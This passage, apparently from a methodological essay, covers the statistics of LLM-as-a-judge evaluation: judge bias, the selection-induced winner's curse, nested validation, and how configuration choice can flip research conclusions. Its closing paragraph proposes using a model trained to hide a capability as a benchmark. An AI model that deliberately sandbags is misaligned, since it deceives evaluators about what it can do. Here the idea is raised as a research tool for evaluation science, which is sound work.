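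Shin's figures also include a case where the less accurate instrument gives a less biased estimate of how common a behaviour is. According to the automatic labels, the behaviour appeared in 225 of the 720 replies, or 31.3%. The judge made 66 errors in its yes-or-no answers, nearly all missed cases, so it flagged only 22.6% of replies. The auditor made 197 errors but flagged 38.1%, because its false alarms partly cancelled its missed cases. Without a correction, the auditor is slightly better for estimating how common the behaviour is, with a bias of 6.8 points compared with −8.6 for the judge, but the judge is much better for finding the replies that contain it.

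A judge whose scores correlate well with a reference overall can also be poor at choosing between answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge's scores had an overall correlation of 0.70 with the reference, but the judge picked the best of four answers to the same prompt only 27.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Overall correlation can be high because a judge recognizes which prompts tend to get good answers, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to one prompt.

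### Why the winning configuration looks better than it is

Picking the best of several elicitation settings inflates its score, and picking the judge with the smallest estimated error usually makes that error look too small. Suppose ten judges all have a bias of 0.06, and the evaluator estimates each judge's bias on a separate set of labels, with a standard error of 0.04. Each estimate is right on average, but the evaluator picks the judge whose estimate is closest to zero, which half the time will be within about 0.01 of zero. On fresh labels, the estimate for that judge would average 0.06.

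*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) calls this selection-induced bias and distinguishes it from the risk of making a poor choice. In the example with ten judges, every choice is equally good, and only the reported error is wrong. A criterion that underestimates every judge's error by the same amount would still rank the judges correctly.

The top candidate's score overstates its true performance more as the number of candidates grows. If all 4,480 configurations in Salinas and colleagues' search had been equally good and their errors independent, the best agreement rate on 400 comparisons would have been about 9 percentage points too high on average. The real inflation was probably much smaller because the configurations judged the same comparisons, so their errors were correlated. Because of this inflation, the result on 3,000 unused comparisons is the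 one to trust.

*Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) shows that the optimism can also build up over a series of decisions, even if each adds little. This could happen to an evaluator who uses the same labels to choose a model, then a prompt, then a scale. The paper proposes a correction based on how far above the average the best of several candidates is expected to score by luck. For example, the best of ten equally good configurations is expected to score about 1.5 standard errors above their average, so a lead of that size is weak evidence that the top configuration is really better.

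More labels help with both problems. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested MIPROv2, a program that proposes instructions for a language model and keeps those that score best on a validation set. With only 16 validation items, six to nine candidates could tie for the best score, and the program kept the first. On TREC, a question-classification task, the reported improvement exceeded the improvement on unused data by 5.5 points. With a larger validation set, this overstatement fell to 0.7 points, and the improvement on unused data doubled from 5.8 to 11.4 points. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) explains part of this pattern mathematically: the overstatement builds up while several candidates are close together and becomes negligible once one has a clear lead.

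Holding back some labels to test the choice, as with elicitation settings, gives an estimate that isn't inflated by the selection. But it leaves fewer labels for choosing, which makes a poor choice more likely.

Nested validation uses the labels more efficiently. With 200 labelled items, it has four steps:

1. Divide the 200 items into five groups of 40.
2. Set one group aside and choose a configuration using the other 160 items.
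3. Estimate that configuration's error on the 40 items set aside.
4. Repeat until every group has been set aside once, then average the five estimates.

The evaluator can then choose the final configuration using all 200 labels. Because the selection procedure may pick different configurations in different rounds, the average estimates how well the whole procedure works. If the picks do differ, the labels probably can't distinguish the leading candidates. Any choice made by looking at the labels, such as dropping a prompt that seemed bad, has to be part of step 2. Otherwise the items set aside have already influenced the result.

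*Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) points out that another level of validation corrects the estimate but doesn't prevent a poor choice. Held-out data and a stable choice don't help if the rule measures the wrong quantity. For example, Lyu and Thompson's rule based on mean bias picked GPT-OSS-120B in all 1,000 splits, and the model's mean bias stayed small on the held-out tasks, but its acceptance share was the furthest from the workers' share.

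### Choosing a configuration by its conclusion

The risk is greater when a researcher can see the conclusion each configuration leads to before choosing one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured this risk in social science, where researchers use language models to label texts and then test hypotheses on the labels. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts. It tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

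By choosing the right configuration, someone could have found a statistically significant effect for 94.4% of hypotheses with no real effect. For hypotheses with a real effect, they could have hidden it in 98.1% of cases and reversed its direction in 68.3%. Readers of the finished study would see only the chosen configuration, which might look reasonable.

Honest researchers who picked a reasonable configuration at random would also reach the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time with the most capable models in the study, and about half the time with the smallest. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance, where error rates approached 70%. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, which resembles Messing's finding that prompt wording on its own contributed little variance. Prompts can still matter, because a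 small change is enough to reverse a borderline result.

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways to reduce the risk. Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30–40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections lowered false positives to the intended rate but raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. Correcting a weak judge's scores involves the same trade-off.

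They recommend that researchers choose the configuration before seeing the results and report every combination they tried. An evaluator can follow the same advice by fixing the candidates, estimand and selection rule in advance, and by choosing with labels that don't reveal which system the choice will favour.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to choose the judge, its prompt and the elicitation settings together by estimated mean squared error, but several studies cover parts of the problem. Saha and colleagues use variance to decide how many times to call a judge on each item, but they keep the judge fixed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares seven judges by their error rates and by the variance left after correction, without varying prompts or elicitation settings. Salinas and colleagues search over judges and prompts together,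 but they optimize for agreement and cost. Lyu and Thompson choose among judges by the error in the reported quantity, but all of the judges score the same fixed responses.

Comparing elicitation settings requires many more human labels, because each setting produces new answers. Suppose an evaluator compares three judges, three judge prompts and three elicitation settings, or 27 configurations. All nine combinations of judge and prompt can share one set of labels, but each elicitation setting needs its own. If each setting needs 100 labels to choose a configuration and another 100 to test the choice, the experiment needs 600 labels, compared with 200 for a single setting.

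Researchers comparing selection rules would first have to decide what quantity they want to estimate. If it is the most that a system can do, they would need a system whose limit they already know, such as a model trained to hide a capability. They could then use the same labels to select one setup for lowest variance and another for lowest total error, and compare how far each setup's estimate is from the known limit at several sample sizes.
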